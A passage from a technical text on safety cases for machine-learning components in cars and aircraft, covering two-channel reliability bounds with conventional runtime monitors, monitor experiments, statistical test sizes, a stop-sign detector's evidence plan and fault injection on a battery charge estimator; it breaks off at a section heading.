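
The system fails only if channels A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault is a permanent property of B and gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

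Multiplying the failure rates would not be valid for two ordinary channels. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure once in a million demands. But even if the channels fail independently of each other on the hard demands, both fail on 1% of them, so the actual joint failure rate is once in 10,000 demands.

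The bound holds only if "perfect" means that B never violates the critical safety properties. A proof that the program matches its specification isn't enough if the specification is wrong. Each channel must also be able to make the system safe on its own, and the two must share very little machinery. The formula treats the two probabilities as known, but assessors have only beliefs about them. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may start to doubt whether the developers understood the requirements for B.

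Littlewood and Rushby cover such doubts by adding a probability *C* that a common cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates. In their example, *C* is 10⁻⁵, *P*<sub>A</sub> is 10⁻³ and *P*<sub>B</sub> is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers improve both *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> to 10⁻⁴, the product becomes a thousand times smaller, but the total only halves because *C* is still 10⁻⁵. At that point, further work on either channel is wasted unless somebody reduces the common causes. In later work on a "quasi-perfect" second channel, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, return to the dependence between assessors' beliefs as a remaining difficulty.

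This division of labour suits AI because developers can estimate a network's failure probability by testing, while a short conventional program can plausibly be perfect. Neither the network nor a learned monitor can take the role of B. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* describes a perfect network as unlikely, given how many ways researchers have found to fool networks with altered inputs.

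### What changes when the second channel is a monitor

At Sizewell B, both channels wait for a dangerous situation and then shut down the reactor. An AI element that keeps a car at the right distance works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby replace its probability of failure on demand with a failure rate, *F*<sub>A</sub>. The bound becomes

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B1</sub>.

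*P*<sub>B1</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. *M*₁ is the rate of failures from anything the monitor and the AI element share, such as a sensor.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for the probability of imperfection. The network from the earlier calculation fails at 10⁻³ per hour, so the best of these values gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target of 10⁻⁸, even if the network and its monitor share nothing. The network would have to improve to 10⁻⁴ per hour to meet the target, so the quality of the AI element still matters when the monitor is very probably perfect.

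The probability of imperfection is easy to confuse with the miss rate. A 1% probability of imperfection means 99% confidence that the monitor never fails, and a single miss in testing would prove it imperfect. A monitor with a 1% miss rate certainly fails sometimes.

False alarms need their own bound, because the monitor can cause them while the AI element is working correctly. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm could be disastrous, the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests that show a low false-alarm rate can relax this requirement to around 10⁻³.

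For perception, the bound covers less than it appears to. The monitor on Flight 903 may have been perfect at detecting roll rates above 40 degrees per second, but such a roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty data bus. Because the match between the monitored property and the real danger varies from one situation to the next, Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability. The car's braking program might likewise be perfect while the radar sometimes fails to detect a motorcycle. The program and radar together are then an imperfect channel, so the engineers can't use the simple product and must again measure how often the channel misses the network's actual failures.

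### How many errors monitors caught in experiments

Yang and Wang measured this for a pedestrian detector, also in CARLA. They wrote a formal rule requiring any pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames, and used software to generate a monitor from it. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of them.

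In one of the 29 runs, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor reacted because a person it had been tracking had disappeared. In the two runs the monitor missed, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue. The monitor met its specification, which included no rule against that mistake.

The detection rate of 93.5% is encouraging, but it is based on only 31 failures, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Yang and Wang also identified failures with the same rule that they gave the monitor, which favours the monitor. A rule about tracked pedestrians can't help someone whom the network never detects. *TRIM* (2026) makes this point about confidence scores in general, since a missed object may leave no candidate detection and therefore no score to check. The monitor raised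 no false alarms in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be up to 3.6% per run, which is far too high for a monitor that triggers emergency braking.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the ODD. The second checked whether the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties were unusual compared with the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections during training. Only the ODD check was a fully conventional monitor, because the other two took their limits from training data.

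The researchers scored the monitors with metrics from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), which separately measure the errors a monitor removes, the errors it lets through, and the correct outputs it rejects. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Share of rejections that were real errors |
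|---|---|---|---|
| **ODD limits** | 23% | 15.9% | 22% |
| **Image properties** | 20% | 15.0% | 21% |
| **Network's internal values** | 20% | 6.6% | 38% |
| **All three** | 48% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. About 18% of the results were wrong among the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20% among all images. Only the monitor based on internal values detected errors much better than chance.

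The test setup partly explains these figures. The researchers used a small network and a strict definition of a correct detection, and they judged each image separately, whereas a real landing system could compare successive images. The ODD monitor is also supposed to reject images outside the permitted approach path, even when the network handles them correctly. Even so, a safety case could not relax the network's safety requirements much by relying on a monitor that misses half of the network's errors.

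The ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor based on the network's internal values caught fewer than 6% of these errors, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. The monitor of image properties caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out abnormal images first and using the network's internal values to judge the rest. They still consider the loss of availability too great for use in safety-critical systems.

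## Collecting evidence for each part and joining it in one argument

Once engineers have assigned each safety requirement to a part of the system, they can plan what evidence to collect for the trained model, for its conventional monitor and for the two working together. In the guide for BSI, Hawkins works through the evidence for the model, using the example of a network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

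### An evidence plan for a detector and its monitor

Suppose the designers add a simple monitor, which Hawkins's example does not have. This short program looks up the car's satellite position in a map of stop signs. If the map shows a sign within 50 metres and the detector has not reported one, the program slows the car. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a similar check that limits the car's speed if the system does not detect a traffic light where it expects one.

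| AI element (stop-sign detector) | Conventional monitor (map program) | Integrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality: label checks, range of weather and light, match with the car's own camera | Requirements tracing: links from each requirement to the code and to a test | Interfaces: both parts use the same units, coordinates and message formats |
| Training records: dataset versions, settings, reasons for choosing the final model | Code coverage: tests run every statement and branch | Timing: delay from camera image to braking when the processor is busy |
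| Performance: rates of missed and false detections, with confidence intervals | Fault injection: lost satellite signal, outdated map, corrupted message | Scenarios: complete approaches to signs in simulation, on a test track and on the road |
| Robustness: tests with haze, rain, glare and partly hidden signs | Formal proof where feasible: the program always commands braking when its conditions hold | Joint failures: how often the map program fails on signs that the detector has missed |

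A proof is feasible for the map program because its conditions are a few comparisons. The proof does not cover a satellite receiver that freezes and keeps reporting the car's last position, so engineers inject that fault and see what the program does. Skoglund and colleagues ran fault-injection tests on their battery estimator.

The same test result can strongly support one claim and barely support another. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an object detector that processes at least 20 images per second from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. This result supports a claim about speed if the hardware is representative, because speed hardly depends on what the images show. It provides very little evidence of how well the detector will find signs on a particular road.

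Simulation lets engineers create a collision without risk, but the images may be unrealistic. A test track gives real sensor data but less control. Road trials add unanticipated events, but these are hard to repeat. Road data is also a weak basis for claims about rare accidents. Bloomfield and colleagues cite 110 human takeovers in 1.4 million miles of automated driving, from which they derive a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles with 95% confidence. Conventional cars in the United States have about 2 crashes per million miles. The automated figure is so high because it in effect counts every takeover as a crash.

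### From the vehicle requirement to the model requirement

The stop-sign case starts with an ISO 26262 analysis, which sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this limit by the number of signs they expect over that distance to get the share of signs the car may miss. If the limit were 0.01 misses and the car passed 20 signs, it could miss one sign in 2,000.

The camera records each sign in many frames, so the car's decision software can wait for several detections before it acts. The system architect considers the frame rate, the number of detections the software needs, the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance. In Hawkins's example, this leads to three requirements:

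- the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres;
- where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames;
- it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 99% requirement exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. It still allows false detections in 1% of frames, which at 20 frames per second is one every five seconds on average. The requirement is therefore safe only if the decision software ignores isolated detections, so the safety case also needs a claim about that software.

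Developers then need a requirement that they can train and test a network against. Hawkins combines all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This metric summarises recall (the share of real signs that the network finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are real) over a range of confidence thresholds. A detection counts as correct only if the box the network draws overlaps the true box enough, so the metric also reflects position.

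Another model requirement covers robustness. The network must reach 0.90 across four levels of rain, four levels of fog, four glare conditions, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obstruction and three degrees of damage to the sign.

### From the model requirement to the data and the test

Hawkins derives five data requirements from the two model requirements. The images must be representative of those from the car's own camera, and the signs must be ones found on UK roads. Each labelled box must enclose the whole sign even if something hides part of it. The dataset must contain the same number of examples of every UK sign, and it must represent every viable combination of the listed conditions.

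The developers have about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes of sign, and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. They then check the images against the requirements:

- They accept images from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical.
- They remove signs that do not apply in the UK.
- They train the people who draw the boxes and check a random sample of their work.
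- They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out some of the very common speed-limit signs.
- They find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. A generative AI model produces rain and glare, and simple mathematical models produce fog.

The developers start from a network already used in an autonomous truck. They train many candidates, keep those that meet both model requirements on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections.

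People who took no part in development then assemble a separate verification dataset. They include images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. In one test, they add increasing artificial haze to the images, and the chosen network still reaches 0.90 at a haze level of 0.5.

### Weak joints in the stop-sign case

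Each step in this chain can look sound even when the link between two steps is weak. The most serious example is the single metric that replaces three safety requirements. Suppose a network finds 90% of the signs with no false detections and misses the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows.

The metric is also a poor substitute for the 1.2-metre requirement. If the network draws a box 10% too wide and 10% too high around a sign, the true box still fills 83% of it, which is a good overlap. But if the car judges distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 73 metres. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three requirements. They do this partly by calculating distances from the video images to show that an overlap poor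 enough to violate the metric also violates the distance requirement. But that does not rule out the opposite case, in which a box passes the metric and still puts the sign too far from its true position. It would be simpler to keep three separate pass criteria and use the combined metric only for comparing candidates.

The German images are another weakness in the argument. Removing signs that the UK does not use makes every remaining sign relevant, but it does not add missing British signs. The backgrounds also remain German. British drivers keep to the left, so signs tend to appear on the other side of the image, and the surrounding road markings and buildings are different too. The data requirement covers only the signs, so the dataset can satisfy it without any images of British roads. A verification dataset recorded in the UK would show whether these differences matter.

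The dataset is also too small to meet its own completeness requirement. The listed conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations. Some are impossible, but one image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take up to 74,304 images, more than the developers have. They would have to justify testing only some combinations, such as pairs of conditions.

The haze result must be converted before the vehicle team can use it, because a haze level of 0.5 is a setting in an image-processing program and a car can at best measure visibility in metres. Hawkins wants the network to perform at least as well as a competent human driver in fog, which requires measuring how human drivers perform on comparable images.

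### How many error-free tests are enough

A test result also needs a sample size behind it. If a detector misses each sign with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it finds *n* signs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, engineers need this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

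For *p* = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so 59 independent signs without a miss are enough. For *p* = 10⁻⁴, the number needed is 29,956. When *p* is small, this number is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the rule to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They set the age threshold just high enough to catch every under-age person in the test set. They warn that choosing the threshold after the test can make the system look more reliable than it is, so the stop-sign team should fix its confidence threshold beforehand. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb, because in practice failures are more likely for some people than for others.

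A perfect test score can support only a weak claim. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a system that identified every traffic light in its test, but they conclude only that it identifies 95% of lights, with 60% confidence. By the same rule, identifying about 18 lights without a miss would be enough to support that claim.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good models. A detector whose true miss rate is half the limit of 10⁻⁴ has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 signs without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) instead derives the number of tests from a confidence interval around the measured failure rate, which allows some failures. For the same detector and limit, its formula gives about 77,000 tests at 95% confidence. The paper also warns that labelled test data takes a long time to obtain, and that existing test cases often do not match the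 distribution of real operating conditions.

This last problem affects the stop-sign case, because its verification dataset deliberately contains many difficult images. Suppose half of its images are foggy, and the network misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 9% in fog. The measured miss rate is then 5%, but if only 2% of real encounters are in fog, the rate on the road is 1.16%. Engineers therefore have to weight the results by how common each condition is on the road, or use one random dataset to measure the rate and another to search for weaknesses.

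*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that a measured failure rate is not enough on its own. A model's failures are spread unevenly over its inputs, so the test set has to be both representative and able to expose failures. Engineers can be more confident in the rate if they understand what causes the errors.

### Why video frames are not independent samples

The formula assumes independent tests, but successive video frames are far from independent. At 30 miles per hour, a car takes six seconds to cover the last 80 metres before a sign. A camera recording 20 frames per second produces 120 images of the sign in that time, and the car moves only about 67 centimetres between images. If a branch hides the sign or low sun shines into the lens, the network will probably miss the sign in many frames in a row.

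Suppose a team tests the network on 500 signs, and the network finds them in all 60,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the team could claim a miss rate below 0.005%. But if the result mostly depends on the individual sign, the team has only 500 independent samples and can only claim a miss rate below about 0.6%. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists this kind of dependence between successive data points among the threats to statistical test results.

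Dependence also makes the 95% requirement ambiguous. A network can meet it by missing 6 of the 120 frames for every sign, which is harmless if the misses are scattered, or by missing every frame for one sign in 20, in which case the car drives past 5% of stop signs. Multiplying the frame probabilities would hide the second case, because ten misses in a row would seem to have a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

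It is safer to count each drive towards a sign as one test and to state the requirement per sign as well as per frame. Recordings of different signs are still not fully independent if the team made them on the same road on the same afternoon. Developers should also keep all images of one sign in the same dataset. If they split the frames at random, the network may be trained on one image of a sign and tested on another taken a twentieth of a second later.

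### Sub-arguments for the model and the monitor

The overall argument usually follows the architecture, with a claim for each part. For the model, many developers can start from AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence they require.

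AMLAS has six stages, which cover the model's scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that AMLAS applies to offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service, and that the assurance work runs alongside development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the network in a pedestrian emergency braking system, states that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

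The stop-sign case has five argument fragments, which roughly match the first five stages of AMLAS, ending with verification. It has no fragment for deployment. A safety case for a real car would also have to show that the network behaves the same way on the car's own processor and camera.

For the monitor, engineers can use the templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl in 2021. The monitor template has separate claims for the AI sensor, the guards and the recovery action. Engineers use a "side claim" to explain why these three together keep the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the reasoning behind the side claim the important part and the structure itself unremarkable.

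The templates also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. One defeater for the map program is that the map may be out of date. The engineers can respond with more evidence, such as records of how quickly new signs reach the map. They can also change the design, or narrow the claim to roads surveyed in the past month. If they can do none of these, the doubt stays visible in the safety case.

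### Claims about the interface and the completeness of the division

Two further claims are easy to leave out because they belong to neither sub-argument. The first concerns the interface between the parts. For example, the detector may measure distance from the camera behind the windscreen, while the map program measures it from an antenna at the back of the roof. Each part passes its own tests, but their distances differ by a couple of metres. The interface must also handle missing messages. If the detector crashes and sends nothing, the map program must not treat this as a report that the road has no sign.

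The other claim is that the division is complete, meaning that every part that can cause the hazard has an owner and evidence. In Hawkins's design, detections go into a database of objects around the car. The database has limited space, so it has to merge some objects and discard others. On a crowded street it could discard a stop sign that the network had detected in every frame. The database is neither an AI model nor a monitor, so an argument with claims for only those two parts would not cover it.

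A compact version of the whole argument could look like this:

- 1. The risk that the car fails to stop at a stop sign is acceptably low on the approved roads.
  - 1.1 The division is complete: every part that can contribute to a missed sign has requirements and evidence. (Hazard analysis, data-flow review.)
  - 1.2 The detector misses no more signs than the vehicle analysis permits.
    - 1.2.1 Meeting the model requirements is enough to meet the vehicle requirements. (Conversion from frames to signs, separate limits for misses and position.)
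    - 1.2.2 The data represents the approved roads. (Dataset checks, recordings from the UK.)
    - 1.2.3 The trained network meets its requirements. (Independent tests with confidence intervals, robustness tests.)
    - 1.2.4 The network in the car performs like the tested one. (Tests on the car's processor.)
  - 1.3 The map program slows the car whenever the map shows a sign that the detector has not reported.
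    - 1.3.1 The code meets its specification. (Tracing, coverage, proof.)
    - 1.3.2 The map and satellite position are accurate enough. (Survey records, fault injection.)
  - 1.4 Other conventional parts, including the object database and the brakes, meet their requirements. (ISO 26262 evidence.)
  - 1.5 The parts exchange correct information in time. (Interface and timing tests.)
  - 1.6 The signs that both the detector and the map program miss are rare enough. (Map program's results on the detector's actual misses, complete driving scenarios.)

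This argument covers only missed signs. The map program cannot prevent a stop for a sign that does not exist. That hazard therefore needs its own top claim, supported mainly by evidence about the detector and the decision software.

### Adding up the evidence in one bound

Engineers can combine the numbers in some of these claims. Kläs and colleagues do this for a stop-sign recogniser that may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 perfectly labelled, representative test images, the recogniser passes if it misses fewer than 149. The table shows how the permitted miss rate changes as they consider more of what happens in service.

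| Factor added to the calculation | Miss rate that testing must rule out |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| The car leaves the intended conditions 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches 85 of about 200 misses | 0.21% |
| A satellite check recognises about half of the cases outside the intended conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the recogniser always fails outside its intended conditions and that every wrong label hides a miss. The runtime check caught 42.5% of the misses in the example, but the calculation uses 30%, the lower end of the confidence interval. If the team relies on test results alone, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64, so checking labels can be more useful than collecting more images.

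Kläs and colleagues give credit in the calculation to a conventional check that uses satellite position to recognise that a car has left Germany, because engineers can estimate how often it works. They give no credit to a learned detector of unfamiliar images, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar, but they still recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence.

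The calculation uses separate 99.99% confidence bounds for the miss rate and the runtime check. Either bound could be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 99.98%. The difference hardly matters here, but if an argument combined twenty bounds at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all of them hold would be zero.

### The objection that the same statistics suit every part

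*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assured its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. The framework distinguishes machine learning from other technology only where necessary, because its statistical methods largely apply to both. This is a reason not to organise all the evidence by technology. A hand-written radar tracker also misses objects sometimes, and ISO 26262's principle of fixing every known error suits it no better than it suits a neural network.

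An example in the framework has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. For each sensor, the engineers add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, so that a sensor with no observed misses does not get a failure probability of zero. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

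*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A test of the whole system without knowledge of its parts would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. The calculation is the same whether a network or a hand-written program processes each sensor's data.

The framework also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI element. BMW's engineers derive that rate by simulating how errors in all the parts combine. In an illustrative scenario, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the car's lane. They simulate it 100,000 times and find a rate of severe or fatal injuries about seven times that of human drivers. The car's speed matters most, so they limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Separate evidence files for a network and a monitor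 would probably not have led to this solution.

Supporters of separate evidence can reply that the framework keeps much of the separation. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the networks that process the sensor data, which are trained on independent datasets. For the program that counts the sensors' votes, it follows ISO 26262, with static code analysis and full line and branch coverage. For software faults in general, the framework relies on these established methods rather than estimating a probability.

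Conventional code and neural networks need different evidence because reviewers can find faults by reading code, but nobody can read a network's weights in the same way. For example, if the voting program measures time with a counter that overflows after 49.7 days, a thousand braking tests would almost certainly miss the fault, but a reviewer could find it in the code. A network's developers have to look for gaps in the data and causes of error, as *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* recommends. To guard against overfitting, which is mainly a problem for learned parts, the framework requires separate validation data and recommends restricting the developers' access to it.

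The objection is therefore convincing for the integrated system, where engineers need one risk model that includes every part's errors, but much less so for the evidence about each part. A statistical model can combine the error rates of a network and a radar tracker, but the evidence supporting each rate is still different.

### What to repeat after retraining

A safety case describes one version of a model, so retraining invalidates part of the argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an outside supplier may also update a model without the system owner's control. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but a car maker that buys its detector has the same problem. The car maker can agree with the supplier that no update goes into a car until the affected evidence is ready.

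| Evidence | After retraining the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and vehicle requirements | Can stand if the car, its use and the approved roads stay the same |
| Dataset checks | Can stand for unchanged images; new images need checking, as does the balance of the whole dataset |
| Training records | New records for the new version |
| Performance and robustness tests | Repeat in full |
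| Tests on the car's processor | Repeat |
| Tracing, coverage and proof for the map program | Can stand if its code and specification stay the same |
| Interfaces and timing | Repeat the tests; the interface specification can stand if nothing in it changes |
| Map program's results on the detector's misses | Repeat |

The performance tests have to cover every condition, even if the developers only added images of rain to the training data. Changing one part of an ordinary program often leaves the rest untouched, but training can adjust weights throughout a network, so detection may improve in rain and get worse in low sun.

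The team does not always have to collect new recordings. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW's engineers store the sensor data and true positions from their test-track experiments and run each new software version on them. This works for detection distance if the sensors are the same. It works less well for complete driving scenarios, because a new version might have braked earlier, and the camera would then have recorded different images.

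Reusing a test set also weakens it. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the test with 59 signs. If a team trains 20 such detectors and tests each on a fresh set of 59 signs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Reusing the signs adds the risk that developers adapt the network to them. The team should therefore keep a final test set for versions it intends to release, and replace the set from time to time.

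The conventional monitor needs attention after a change to the AI part, even if the monitor's own code is unchanged. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a change may require new protections in the guards. If a monitor relies on a confidence value the network learned to produce, they expect engineers to recalibrate the monitor's threshold after any change to the model. The new network may also take longer to process an image, which leaves the monitor less time to react.

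The assumption most likely to fail is that the monitor covers the new model's errors as well as it covered the old model's. Suppose the old detector misses 500 of 10,000 stop signs, and the map program fails on 10 of those. The retrained detector misses only 200, but it has trouble with newly installed, highly reflective signs, many of which are not on the map yet. If the map program fails on 20 of the 200, the car now drives past twice as many stop signs, even though the detector is better and the monitor has not changed.

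## Worked example: a battery charge estimator with a conventional monitor

Skoglund and colleagues at RISE studied a neural network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery has left. They worked through the division between AI and conventional elements, the monitor, and part of the evidence. The conventional monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The network has only three numerical inputs and one output, so the case avoids most of the problems that camera images bring.

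### How a wrong estimate can lead to a battery fire

A battery's state of charge is the charge it still holds, usually given as a percentage of its capacity. No sensor measures it directly. Conventional estimators add up the current flowing in and out, look up the charge that corresponds to the battery's voltage at rest, or use a physical model of the cell's chemistry. The relation between these measurements and the charge is nonlinear and shifts with temperature, age and the rate of discharge.

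Min (2025), in *Your electric car doesn’t use AI for battery charging yet*, reports that Skoglund considers AI attractive here because cell designs change quickly and conventional methods are slow to adapt. Those methods also miss some effects of ageing that a trained model could capture. Carmakers have held back because nobody can look inside a network to find out what went wrong.

The car uses the estimate to predict its range and to avoid overcharging or deeply discharging the battery. Suppose the battery is 95% full and the network reports 75%. A charger that relied on this figure would try to add 25% of the battery's capacity when there is room for only 5%. Overcharging heats the cells and breaks down the electrolyte. In extreme cases it causes thermal runaway, in which the heat drives reactions that release more heat. RISE's *Battery fire safety* warns that a failing battery can release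 toxic and flammable gas, and that a local failure can spread through the whole battery.

An underestimate is therefore more dangerous than an overestimate, which might leave the driver stranded. Skoglund and colleagues paid particular attention to underestimates because they associate these errors with the most severe hazard, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

### Which parts follow which standard

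Under the researchers' rule for applying the two standards, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the charge estimator as a whole and the trained network inside it. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, the voltage, current and temperature sensors, and the vehicle function that uses the estimate. It also covers ordinary code inside the estimator, such as the routine that scales each measurement to between 0 and 1 before it enters the network.

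The monitor follows the actuator/monitor pattern, with the network as the complex component. Skoglund and colleagues propose this monitor, or "safety cage", as the natural boundary between conventional and AI-specific assessment. An assessor can judge the cage with familiar methods and limit the AI-specific work to the network inside it.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because the monitor is designed to handle only some of the estimator's failures. It protects against thermal runaway, but protection against everything else still depends partly on the network.

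### Assigning the sensor failures

The estimator acts as a sensor for the rest of the car, so the researchers started from the typical sensor failures in ISO 26262. The estimate may be out of range, such as 120%, or offset, such as always ten percentage points too low. It may also stick at a plausible value, such as 60% throughout an hour's drive, or oscillate between two values.

ISO 26262 also lists measures against these failures. The researchers assigned each measure to the monitor or the network. The measures assigned to the network became three "AI concerns", AIC1 to AIC3.

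| Assigned to | Measure | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor** | Compare redundant inputs or models, or let them vote | Offset, stuck |
| **Monitor** | Check that different sensors agree with each other | Offset, oscillating |
| **Monitor** | Check that the estimate is plausible | Offset, out of range |
| **AI element (AIC1)** | Detect abnormal behaviour during normal operation | Stuck, oscillating |
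| **AI element (AIC2)** | Feed in test patterns and compare the output with the expected answer | Stuck, offset |
| **AI element (AIC3)** | Detect invalid sensor inputs and respond to them | Out of range |

All four failures appear on both sides of the boundary. An assessor who has accepted the monitor's plausibility check must therefore still consider offset, because AIC2 requires evidence that the network's own offsets are small enough.

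AIC3 seems to belong on the conventional side. Checking whether a voltage lies between two limits takes a few lines of ordinary code, which would fall under ISO 26262 by the paper's rule. The network needs AI-specific evidence for how it handles values that pass the check.

The researchers add two concerns about the training data, its quality and whether it still applies as the cells age.

### The network and its data

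The researchers used a network from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021) instead of training their own. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network carries information forward through a sequence of measurements. This one has two LSTM layers of 256 cells each, followed by three ordinary layers.

The network produces each estimate from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature, taken a tenth of a second apart, so each estimate covers 30 seconds of data. The network stores nothing from earlier estimates, so an error in one does not carry over into the next unless the fault that caused it is still present.

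The data came from a laboratory in Canada. *LG 18650HG2 Li-ion Battery Data* (Kollmeyer, Vidal and colleagues, 2020) describes tests on a single new cell in a temperature-controlled chamber. The equipment measured voltage and current to within 0.1% of full scale, which is 5 millivolts on a 5-volt channel. Skoglund and colleagues ran their experiment at room temperature (25°C) and report that the training data contained only six discharge cycles.

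Data from one new cell provide no evidence about ageing, which was one of Skoglund's reasons for using AI, and little evidence about other cells. Wong and colleagues trained a second network on data from 27 cells that a manufacturer had charged and discharged until they wore out. The typical error (root mean square) was 3.2 to 3.4 percentage points for the two types of test with only one cell for training and one for testing, and at most 0.8 points for the other types.

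### Injecting faults into the inputs

Skoglund and colleagues chose robustness testing, which they link to AIC2, as their example of AI-specific evidence. They corrupted the recorded measurements before giving them to the network. In each run they fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of the discharge. They then compared the network's estimates with those from the clean data.

Each input is a 64-bit floating-point number. The first bit holds the sign, the next 11 hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and the remaining 52 hold its digits. The researchers injected faults into bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, for a total of 372 faults (62 × 3 × 2). They left out the first two bits because a fault there could produce a number large enough to trigger an exception.

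Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Faults in the exponent had the largest effect, and the effect fell steeply from one mantissa bit to the next.

For faults that fixed a bit at 1, the researchers also showed how the error changed as the battery emptied.

| Input | Bit with the largest effect | Charge range where errors peaked |
|---|---|---|
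| **Voltage** | 11 | Below about 44% |
| **Current** | 12 | Above about 72.6% |
| **Temperature** | 12 | Below about 32.9% |

The size of a change in the input data was a poor predictor of its effect on the network's estimates. When the researchers fixed bits at 0, the temperature values changed more than the voltage or current values, but corrupting temperature changed the estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature less weight, so an engineer who inspected only the corrupted data would have wrongly expected the temperature faults to have the largest effect.

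### Why some bits had no effect

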